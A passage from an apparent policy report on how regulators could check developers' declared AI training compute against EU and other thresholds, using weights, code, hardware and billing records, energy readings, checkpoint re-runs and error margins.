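All of these tests are far smaller than a training run large enough to cross a threshold. Even in RPEG's test, which used the largest cluster, one training update for the 13-billion-parameter model with the largest batch takes about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the European threshold for systemic risk.

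The tests also gave every predictor a true description of the run. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold might understate the number of steps or the size of the model, and even a perfect predictor would then return the time for the run described instead of the actual run. Researchers would have to test whether a predictor could expose this by altering the descriptions of measured runs, for example by cutting the number of steps by 20%, and counting how many false descriptions it detected and how many true ones it wrongly flagged. PreRun's data would allow such a test, but the existing results are not encouraging. Even in the best case for training, Claude with five examples on the Trainer runs, half of the predictions for true descriptions were off by 19% or more.

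## Which parts of a declared figure the architecture can confirm

Supporters of compute thresholds often argue that outsiders can verify training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists external verifiability among six features that make training compute a good basis for regulation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the same point and adds that a threshold is ineffective if regulators cannot tell whether a developer has reached it.

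Neither work relies on the architecture for verification. Heim and Koessler suggest using the companies that rent out chips, which can measure a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or data. The Institute's article mentions those companies' billing records and proposals to build monitoring into the chips. Both works describe what could be done. In a review of current practice, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) concludes that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

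Ansari's American example is the revoked executive order, but California's SB 53 is no stronger on this point. The review also predates the European Commission's enforcement powers, which help only if the Commission can tell from documents and models how much compute a developer used.

### A test of independence

A check is independent if its result does not depend on inputs that only the developer can supply. To test this, a checker can ask, for each input, whether the developer could report a different value without changing anything the checker can observe. If so, the checker cannot detect a false value for that input.

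A written description of the architecture cannot independently confirm a declared figure, because it is another statement by the developer. A checker needs at least the weights (the trained values of the parameters) and the code that runs the model. Anyone can download these for an open model, and the AI Office can request access to a closed one. The rest of this section assumes that the checker has the weights and the code.

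### Parameters and operations per token

The weights are arrays of numbers, so a checker can count the parameters directly. A developer cannot plausibly claim 70 billion parameters for a model whose files contain 100 billion. The code shows how the model uses the arrays, so the checker can also calculate the number of operations per token.

The arrays in a mixture-of-experts model's files are not enough to determine how many experts process each token. DeepSeek-V3's files contain 257 experts in most layers, but the number used for each token is set in the model's configuration. A developer that understated this number would probably be caught, because running the model with fewer experts than it used in training should make its predictions worse.

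Developers can also shrink a model after training it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions pruning, which removes parameters to make the model cheaper to run. If a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters and pruned 30 billion before release, a count based on the released weights would be 30% too low. The checker therefore needs the weights from the end of training and has to trust the developer to hand over the right ones.

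Frozen parameters, which require less arithmetic during training, look like any others in the finished model. A checker who also has the weights from the start of the training stage can compare the two sets, and parameters with identical values in both were probably frozen. Comparing weights does not reveal how many tokens the developer trained on at each context length, and the configuration gives only the longest context the model accepts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the treatment of attention and context length changed the compute total by 4% to 15%.

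### Tokens, epochs and restarts

The amount of training text has a much larger effect, and it is not part of the architecture. Training changes the values of the parameters but not their number or arrangement, so a model trained on 36 trillion tokens has the same computation graph as one trained on 3.6 trillion. The Commission's 600-million-parameter example is just above the indicator for general-purpose models, and the shorter run would put it far below.

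The European Commission chose training compute partly because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. This combination is a drawback for outsiders, because they can measure the number of parameters but not the number of training examples it is multiplied by.

Take the developer that declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose its model is dense and has 100 billion parameters, and the developer says it trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula 6PD gives

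6 × 100 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The arithmetic is correct and the weights confirm the parameter count. But if the developer trained on 25 trillion tokens, the total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Understating the tokens by 40% lowers the calculated compute by 40%. Including attention and every scalar operation in the count would not reveal the error, because those terms also grow with the number of tokens.

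Suppose the developer used batches of 10 million tokens on 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. Each step takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1.2 seconds. The declared 15 trillion tokens amount to 1.5 million steps, so a learned cost predictor that estimates the time per step exactly will give a total of 21 days. The real run had 2.5 million steps and lasted 35 days. If the developer also declares 21 days, its figures will agree with each other and with the prediction.

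D is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats, so counting the tokens in the training data is not enough to confirm it. A developer that goes through a dataset of 15 trillion tokens four times has trained on 60 trillion tokens.

The training code and its by-products do contain evidence of D, the number of training tokens. The code usually sets a batch size and a planned number of steps. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which they can resume training. With PyTorch's version of Adam, the saved optimizer state includes a count of the steps taken so far. Multiplying steps by batch size gives the number of tokens. This check would catch an honest mistake, but a developer could falsify the step count in a saved file without affecting the model.

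Hardware failures add some computation that cannot be inferred from the weights, because after each failure the developer has to return to the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. The amount is usually small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures during Llama 3's training, about one every three hours, reduced utilisation by only 1%. A developer that goes back weeks because training went badly discards far more computation. Whether it has to count that computation depends on the accounting rules.

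### Estimating training length from the finished model

Training length does affect the values of the parameters, and therefore how well the model performs. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use benchmark scores to estimate how much compute went into pre-training. Scaling laws relate a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, to its size, data and compute, and loss helps to predict benchmark scores. The regulator could then investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The method would require no confidential information.

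The difficulty is precision. DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted this formula to its own models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model with 100 billion parameters, the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.848 after 15 trillion training tokens and 1.837 after 25 trillion. To tell these token counts apart, a checker would have to detect a 0.6% difference in loss. The law's constants came from smaller models and depend on the training text and tokenizer, so a checker could not expect them to fit another company's model that closely.

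Better training methods have the same effect on performance as more compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were seven months ahead of everyone else's could honestly declare 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that performed like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25.

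Later training stages make a declared figure even harder to confirm. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute. A developer could also train its model to do badly on well-known benchmarks.

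Erben and colleagues propose the method for spot checks on models that are clearly below the threshold, which seems the right use for it. A model declared at 10^24 FLOP that performs like models trained with 10^25 FLOP deserves a closer look, although good post-training might explain the result. A regulator cannot tell from performance whether a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens or 25 trillion.

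### Computation that leaves no mark on the architecture

Even when D is correct, a count based on it may miss much of the computation behind a model. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the program searched through many possible continuations, while training on the move took only about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training passes would miss 99.8% of the total.

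Language models increasingly learn from generated text too. A developer may have the model write several answers to a question, score them, and train only on the best. As the count for Tülu showed, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the developer generates k tokens for every token it trains on, using the same model for both, then

FLOP per trained token = (6 + 2k) × P

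Erben and colleagues give the examples of keeping the best of 10 answers, or the top 1% of 100. If the answers are equally long, the first takes 26 FLOP per parameter for each trained token and the second takes 206, so the usual count of 6 captures 23% of the compute in the first case and 3% in the second. The discarded answers aren't used to update the parameters, so a developer that trains on the same answers ends up with the same weights whether it discarded nine others or none.

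The generated text may also come from a teacher, an often larger model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. The new model's weights do not show how large the teacher was or how long it was trained, and even an honest developer of the new model may not know. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset used to teach models which answers people prefer, draws on 17 models, and the companies behind many of them have not disclosed their training compute.

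Merging also hides computation. Developers can combine several trained models by averaging their parameters. The result has the same number and arrangement of parameters as each original, so five merged models look like one model trained once.

### Which computation counts

Whether a developer may leave out this computation depends on which rules apply. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts the computation from every activity meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

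Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Developers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring every round is impractical. In 2024, Heim and Koessler also found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Fine-tuning's small share of compute has since become a weaker reason to exclude it. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

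Erben and colleagues recommend counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training. AlphaGo Zero's self-play meets the second criterion, because the games reflect the program's strength at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different program. Generating ordinary synthetic data does not count, because the developer can store the data and use it to train other models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

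Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, take nearly the opposite view. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including failed experiments and multiplications by zero, because developers could use any exemption to hide compute. They make exceptions for free, open resources from other developers and for work that only reduces risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety work because it is often hard to separate from work that makes a model more capable.

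| Computation | Recital 111 | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Self-play and similar samples that depend on the model in training | Not named | Counts | Counts |
| Training a separate teacher | Not named | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher is a free, open model from another developer |
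| Abandoned training branches | Not named | Does not count | Counts |
| Earlier training of another developer's open model, used as a starting point | Not named | Counts | Does not count |
| Work that only reduces risks to society | Not named | No exemption | Does not count |

"Not named" does not mean exempt, because the recital's examples are not a complete list.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how narrow accounting can mislead. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but the model also learned from DeepSeek-R1, whose cost was not included. However, DeepSeek built R1 from V3's pre-trained base, so adding all of R1's compute would count that pre-training twice. If post-training was 20% of R1's total, the extra compute was about a quarter of V3's pre-training. That would raise V3's 6PD total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the European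 threshold.

The narrower rules can give different totals for the same training. If a developer merges separately trained models by averaging, Erben and colleagues would add up the training compute of each, counting any shared base once. If the developer instead assembles them into a mixture-of-experts model, they would count only the largest. Ten models trained separately with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^26 FLOP if averaged, but 10^25 FLOP if assembled into a mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could use the mixture-of-experts rule to hide compute, but they have seen no evidence of this and consider the rule practical for now.

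A broader rule closes such gaps but is harder to check from the architecture, because it counts more computation that the architecture does not reflect. Casper and colleagues would require developers to produce itemised reports that auditors can examine. These reports would give auditors more to question, but auditors would still need other evidence to find items the developer left out.

### Generated samples that move a total across the threshold

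Suppose the developer with the 100-billion-parameter model reported its 15 trillion tokens accurately, so 6PD is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic and came from a dense teacher with 400 billion parameters, which the same developer had trained on 10 trillion tokens. The developer kept a quarter of the text the teacher generated, so the teacher generated 4 trillion tokens in total.

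Each generated token took 2 × 400 × 10^9 = 8 × 10^11 FLOP, ignoring attention. The table adds the developer's computation one item at a time.

| Computation included | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model on 15 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating the 1 trillion tokens it kept | 0.8 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating the 3 trillion tokens it discarded | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.22 × 10^25 |
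| Training the teacher | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.62 × 10^25 |

Erben and colleagues would count only the first row, which leaves the model below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count all four. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation and makes no exception for text that the developer later discards, so stopping at the third row seems closest to its wording. On that reading, the compute used to generate the discarded text puts the model over the threshold.

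Generating 1.25 trillion tokens adds 10^24 FLOP, so the total passes 10^25 if the developer discards more than a fifth of what the teacher writes. The model's weights, computation graph and training data are the same whichever rows the developer includes in its declared figure. A checker would first have to know that the developer had used a teacher, and would then need the generation records to find the discarded text. Erben and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. A developer that had bought the text from another company might not know the discard rate itself.

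The table below sorts the inputs by where a checker could find them. The third column lists weaker evidence than the second, because the developer can edit code and logs without changing the model.

| Input | Visible in the weights | Visible in code or logs | Known only to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Yes | Yes | Whether it pruned the model after training |
| Operations per token | Partly | Yes | Whether training used the same settings |
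| Frozen parameters | Only by comparison with the starting weights | Yes | Whether the starting weights are genuine |
| Context lengths | No | Yes | Whether the run followed the plan |
| Tokens processed, including repeats | No, apart from a rough estimate based on performance | Yes, as steps × batch size | Whether the records are genuine |
| Restarts and abandoned branches | No | Yes | Whether the logs are complete |
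| Discarded samples | No | Yes, in records of the generation process | Whether it kept all the records |
| Teacher models | No | Sometimes | Whether it used one, if the records do not mention it |
| Models merged into the final one | No | Yes, in earlier checkpoints | How many there were, if it deleted the checkpoints |

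## Checks against hardware records, energy use and re-run training

Training on more text takes more chip time and more electricity, even if the finished model looks the same. Other companies often rent out the chips and supply the power, so they may also have records of how much the developer used. A checker could also repeat parts of the training or ask for a mathematical proof of how many steps it took.

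### Chips, time, speed and utilisation

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers. In the European Commission's notation,

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average utilisation. For 10,000 H100s running for 21 days at half their peak speed, the formula gives

10,000 × 1.81 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

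If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

Erben and colleagues recommend estimating compute from hardware records as the main method for regulators, because it is simple, reveals little about the model and works for any training technique. The records would include the computation for AlphaGo Zero's self-play, which a count of the training passes misses almost entirely. They would also include the computation for samples that a developer generates on its own chips and later discards. They would not include the computation used to generate text that the developer buys from another company's model.

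Chip-hours don't show how much of the computation counts under the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers testing for systemic risk should include the computation used to generate synthetic data, even data they discard, unless the data is public. They can leave out evaluations, training a teacher model, recomputation, and experiments that improve the model only through what the engineers learn. A cluster may do all of this work during the same months, and only the developer's logs would show how much time each part took.

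Those logs can be enormous. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they suggest accepting averages instead of a log for every chip. That would make reporting practical, but the checker would receive a summary written by the developer.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to confirm. Engineers usually calculate it from the number of tokens the cluster processes per second:

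U = 6P × (D ÷ L) ÷ (N × H)

If the developer puts this utilisation value into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel out and leave 6PD. The developer has then reported its architecture-based count twice, and the two figures will agree even if D is false. A separate estimate needs a utilisation value from another source, such as activity counters on the chips, a prediction or an assumption.

An assumed utilization rate can be badly wrong. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts. A checker who used the Commission's illustrative 50% instead of 18% would overestimate that run's compute by a factor of 2.8. The 18% covers only the time when the cluster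 was executing steps, so a checker who starts from total rental time needs an even lower figure.

Peak speed can also be ambiguous. Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and some have a faster mode for matrices in which half of the parameters are zero. The checker has to know which kind of arithmetic the developer used before choosing a figure from the manufacturer's datasheet.

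### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose a concordance check, in which the developer reports training compute by both methods and the regulator compares the results. They cite a 2022 analysis in which the two methods typically agreed, and differed by at most a factor of two, even when the analysts had to guess some of the inputs. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten in a developer's figures as evidence of non-compliance. They consider the check highly feasible because the Commission can already request the necessary documents.

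When nobody has measured utilisation separately, the check amounts to asking whether the two reports imply a plausible value:

implied utilisation = 6PD ÷ (N × L × H)

This is a weak test. For example, the developer with a 100-billion-parameter model declares 15 trillion tokens, or 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but really trained on 25 trillion. If its hardware records are genuine and show 10,000 H100s running for 35 days, or 8.4 million chip-hours, those chips could have performed 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. The declared figure then implies a utilisation of 30%, which is ordinary, so the checker has no reason to suspect the token count. Any total between 4.2 and 12.6 million chip-hours would put the declared run's utilisation within the normal range.

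If the developer also falsifies the hours, it can make the two estimates agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement cannot detect fraudulent reports, because the checker is comparing one statement by the developer with another. Requesting more kinds of records helps, since a false account has to match all of them. Employees who know the real figures can also come forward, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

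### DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours

A checker who doesn't know the utilisation can assume it is 100%. No chip can run faster than its peak speed, so N × L × H is an upper limit on the operations the cluster performed. If that limit is below the threshold, the run's compute must be too.

DeepSeek reported that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 built to comply with export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the model and its hardware, the H800 has slower 64-bit arithmetic and slower links between chips. Training uses neither 64-bit arithmetic nor the links for its matrix multiplications, so the H100's peak speed should apply. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is

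2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This limit is less than 1% below the European threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 floating-point operations. Another 21,000 chip-hours, or about ten hours on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, would have raised the limit above that threshold.

But DeepSeek trained the model partly with 8-bit numbers. If all the operations had used them, the limit would be 2.0 × 10^25. For a run that mixes the two formats, it is

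limit = 9.9 × 10^24 ÷ (1 − q/2)

where q is the share of operations in 8 bits. The limit passes 10^25 once q exceeds about 1.5%. The Commission's rules give no discount for the shorter numbers. Even with exact chip-hours, a checker could not use this limit to show that DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold.

Counting the model's operations gives a much clearer answer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts training at about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training. The table compares this count with the reported hours.

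| Peak speed used | Upper limit | Estimate at 50% utilisation | Utilisation implied by the operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 37% |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 19% |

The implied utilisation is slightly too low in both rows because the hours include later training stages and the token count does not. On the 16-bit figures, the two methods agree to within a factor of two. On the 8-bit figures, an analyst who assumes 50% utilisation gets a total 2.7 times the operation count and just below the threshold.

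When a chip runs several number formats and the records cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, accepting that this may overestimate the total. For DeepSeek-V3, this choice doubles the hardware-based estimate, so a regulator following the advice would also need a measured utilisation.

DeepSeek supplied all of these inputs. If the owner of a rented data centre had recorded the same hours, the checker would have an independent limit on compute, though that limit would still depend on the numerical precision used.

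### The Commission's Model H

One of the sample models in the Commission's guidelines shows how far an assumed utilisation can mislead. The guidelines describe Model H only as a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips with 80 GB of memory. Assuming 50% utilisation, the hardware formula gives

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

which the guidelines state as 6.5 × 10^23. The model is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B, since Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, its model card, lists 370,000 hours on the same chip. The card also gives the inputs for an architecture-based count, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens:

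6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The two estimates differ by a factor of 9.9, and the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, 10^23, lies between them. Under the tenfold rule, a slightly larger gap would count as evidence of non-compliance, even though both estimates use figures from the same public document, which Meta had no obvious reason to falsify.

If the hours and the count are both right, the chips averaged about 5% of their peak speed. That would be unusually low, so the count may also leave something out. Attention is too small to explain the gap. The released model has 16 layers with a width of 2,048, so attention at a context length of 8,192 tokens would add 22% to the count if masked positions are excluded, or 43% if they are included. Either way, the total stays below 10^23.

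A more promising explanation is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Meta used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as teachers. Besides the text itself, the small model learned from the scores that the teachers gave to possible next tokens. To produce these scores, each teacher has to run a forward pass over the text, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If both teachers processed all 9 trillion tokens, that would take

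2 × (8 + 70) × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is more than the chips could have performed in 370,000 hours, even at their full 16-bit speed. The card lists a separate 86,000 hours for generating these scores, apparently for the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models together. In that time, at full 16-bit speed, both teachers could process only about 2 trillion tokens. Meta must therefore have used at least one of the teachers on only part of the text, used fewer tokens than the maximum it states, or run the teachers at lower precision.

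Adding all 86,000 hours to the architecture-based count, at 50% utilisation, raises it to 2.2 × 10^23, still only a third of the Commission's figure. The 370,000 hours that the Commission used do not include those 86,000. Distillation may also have lengthened the main run, because the chips have to load the teachers' scores along with the text. The card does not break down the 370,000 hours, so they may include later training stages or repeated work.

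Meta also says it made the small model by pruning a larger one and then used distillation. If the larger model was Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, its original training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines count the earlier training of reused parameters when a provider tests for systemic risk. They are less clear about the lower indicator of 10^23 FLOP, for which they count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Model H may therefore belong above the lower indicator, but assuming 50% utilisation is a poor reason to put it there. With the same hours, the estimate falls below the indicator at any utilisation under 7.6%.

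### Billing records and expected chip-hours

Cloud companies record which chips a customer rented and for how long, for billing. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these records to check a developer's declaration. The hardware configuration helps to identify the type of work, since a customer that rents tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is probably training a large model. Regulators could then estimate the customer's compute budget by multiplying the chips' peak speed by rental time and an assumed utilisation. Data on network traffic and chip activity would make the estimate more precise.

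Both kinds of estimate are upper limits on a single run, because the developer may also have used the chips for experiments or for running finished models. If the developer rented chips from several companies, the checker needs records from all of them.

A learned cost predictor is most useful here. The checker gives the predictor the architecture and the training settings, and converts the predicted time per step into the number of chip-hours that the declared training should have needed:

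expected chip-hours = (D ÷ tokens per batch) × seconds per step × N ÷ 3,600

In the example, the declared 1.5 million steps, at 1.21 seconds each on 10,000 chips, should take 5.04 million chip-hours. The rental company's bill is for 8.4 million, or 67% more. A 10% error in the prediction would raise the expected total to at most 5.6 million. The false declaration passed the concordance check, but comparing it with the bill reveals the extra chip-hours.

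The developer might still have an honest explanation. On the Vista supercomputer, slow exchanges between machines made the average training step up to twice as long as the fastest. In the Beam run, slow steps after restarts lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%, which adds 17% to the time needed for the same work. Model H gives the clearest reason for caution, because its tokens and parameters would need only about 37,000 chip-hours at 50% utilisation, a tenth of what Meta reported.

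A surplus is therefore a reason to ask what the extra hours were for. To interpret it, regulators would need to know how many hours honest developers use beyond the predicted amount. The published tests of NeuSight and similar predictors compare predicted times with measured times for operations and steps, not with the hours billed for a complete run. The checker also still depends on the developer for the batch size and the division of work among the chips, because both affect the time per step.

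Getting the records may be harder than doing the calculation. Some of the largest developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as the cloud provider. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.2 on a cluster it built itself, so no outside provider has billing records to compare with the model card. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which means the Commission cannot directly obtain many of the records. As an alternative, they suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to prove compliance.

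Public information about who owns large clusters is less useful for checking a particular run. The revoked US executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s. At 50% utilisation, a cluster of that size could perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in 56 hours. Owning one shows that a company could have crossed the threshold, but it is almost no help in working out how much compute a particular model used.

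### Energy and power

Erben and colleagues suggest estimating chip-hours from the energy figure in a model's technical documentation. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts. Excluding cooling and other equipment, the 5.04 million chip-hours expected for the declared run in the example would use at most 3.5 gigawatt-hours, while the real 8.4 million could use up to 5.9.

Energy use is a separate check only if somebody measured the electricity. In the Llama 3.2 model card, Meta uses the chips' maximum power, adjusted for the data centre's efficiency, instead of a meter reading. It estimates emissions of 107 tonnes for the 1-billion-parameter model and 133 tonnes for the 3-billion-parameter model. Both come to 0.289 kilograms per chip-hour, so calculating chip-hours from these estimates would only recover the hours Meta had put in. The electricity supplier's meter would be better evidence, although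 it usually covers a whole building rather than a single training run.

With more detailed power readings, it may be possible to estimate the operations directly. In 2026, a researcher tested this on two linked Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip. The estimator had no access to the training code. It used three signals: the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was, and how much data passed between them. Its basic formula was

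FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher wrote a program that imitated language-model training on random tokens, and ran it with 91 combinations of settings. The models had between 3 and 32 layers and contexts of 128 to 4,096 tokens. Three combinations kept the chips busy less than 80% of the time, so the researcher dropped them and ran the other 88 ten times each. The correct counts of floating-point operations came from PyTorch's FlopCounterMode. The researcher used a random two-thirds of the workloads to set the constants in the formula and the rest to test it, and repeated this split 200 times.

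| Estimator | Signals | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Power, memory activity and traffic between chips | 15.1% |
| Formula | Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula | Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | All three signals and running time | 10.4% |

Adding the other two signals to power made the simple formula worse, so they evidently contained little information that power did not already provide. The neural network did better with all three signals, perhaps because it could learn non-proportional relationships. It performed equally well whether it estimated the operations directly or corrected the power-only formula.

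An error of 10.4% is well within the 30% margin that the Commission allows providers, but half of the workloads had larger errors. The researcher also calibrated the constants on the same two chips used for the test, with similar workloads and only 16-bit numbers. A checker would have to repeat this calibration for each type of chip and precision, then test whether it holds for thousands of chips working together. The power readings came from sensors on the chips, so a checker would also need a meter that the developer does not control.

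Deliberate evasion raised the estimator's error. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation could be hidden, but that re-running the declared work and using other information can tighten the limit considerably.

Monitoring built into the chips could be more precise. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal in which chips log their own activity, inspectors examine the logs, and authorities track chips through the supply chain. This could expose false declarations and undeclared runs. But the technology is not yet available, and a complete system would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

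### Benchmark scores, repeated training and cryptographic proofs

Testing the finished model is the cheapest way to look for signs of undeclared training. Running a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over an hour on one H100 at half its peak speed. Generating long answers takes more time, but still far less compute than training. A regulator could run these tests today on any model it can use. The results would be imprecise, because the expected difference in loss between training on 15 trillion and 25 trillion tokens is so small.

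Re-running parts of the training gives much stronger evidence. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the code, the settings and the order of the training text. During training, the developer also gives the checker a hash of each checkpoint, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. Afterwards, the checker chooses some of the intervals and repeats the training steps in each one, starting from the checkpoint at its beginning. The result should match the next checkpoint.

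If a share f of the intervals is false and the checker re-runs k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps divides the declared run of 1.5 million steps into 1,500 intervals. If 10% of the intervals are false, re-running 30 chosen at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false interval. Those 30 are 2% of the training and would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about ten hours on the original 10,000 chips.

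Shorter intervals between checkpoints would reduce the compute needed for each test but require more storage. A checkpoint of the 100-billion-parameter model, with 32-bit parameters and Adam's two running averages, takes up 1.2 terabytes. Keeping 1,500 of them takes 1.8 petabytes, and saving one every 100 steps would take 18 petabytes.

Re-running a random sample of intervals is good at finding errors spread throughout a run but may miss an isolated one. The checker should therefore also re-run the intervals in which the parameters changed most, and confirm that the first checkpoint contains random starting values. If the checkpoints form an unbroken sequence from the first one to the released model, the checker has evidence of the number of training steps beyond the developer's own claim.

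Developers already save checkpoints, but they would have to agree to this procedure before training starts, because they cannot recreate missing checkpoints later without repeating the training. The checker would also need the training text, the code and suitable chips. Re-running training rarely gives exactly the same numbers, since chips may add values in a different order and round them differently. The checker therefore has to decide how much difference to accept, and accepting too much would weaken the test.

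Re-running just 100 steps on the original cluster could improve the comparison with billing records by replacing the predictor's estimate of time per step with a measurement. This would take about two minutes at the declared speed.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true while keeping the information behind it secret. In principle, it could let a checker confirm the training without seeing the text or the parameters. The developer would publish the hash of its finished model and prove that a stated number of training steps, starting from random parameters, had produced that model. The checker could verify the proof without repeating the training.

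The main obstacle is that proving a calculation takes far more arithmetic than performing it. Even if the proof needed only 100 times as much arithmetic as the declared training, it would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP, 90 times the European threshold. This restricts the technique to much smaller models for now. Kimpson and colleagues also note that cryptographic proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, so a regulator would have to require them before the run began.

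A proof of the training steps would also leave out the forward passes used to generate discarded text. The Commission's guidelines count those passes when the text is not public, so the developer would have to prove the generation separately, and the checker would have to know it had happened.

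## Prediction error near a threshold

Estimation error matters most when a model's training compute is close to a threshold, where an honest error of 10% can decide whether a developer has to notify the authorities. It hardly matters for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which is far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold whether its training took 3.8 or 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The ambiguous band

The European Commission allows providers a 30% margin of error because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. It expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

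The margin is a share of the reported figure, not of the true one. If a provider reports R, the true value can lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. The report is therefore compatible with a true value on either side of 10^25 when

0.7R < 10^25 < 1.3R

which holds for any R between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. This is the ambiguous band. The developer that declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP is inside it, because its true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 without breaching the Commission's standard of accuracy. To be clear of the threshold, it would have to report less than 7.7 × 10^24.

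The band is wider if the checker's estimate could be off by a factor of two, which was the largest gap analysts found between hardware-based and architecture-based estimates in the 2022 comparison.

| Threshold | Ambiguous band, 30% margin | Ambiguous band, factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^22 to 1.43 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 |
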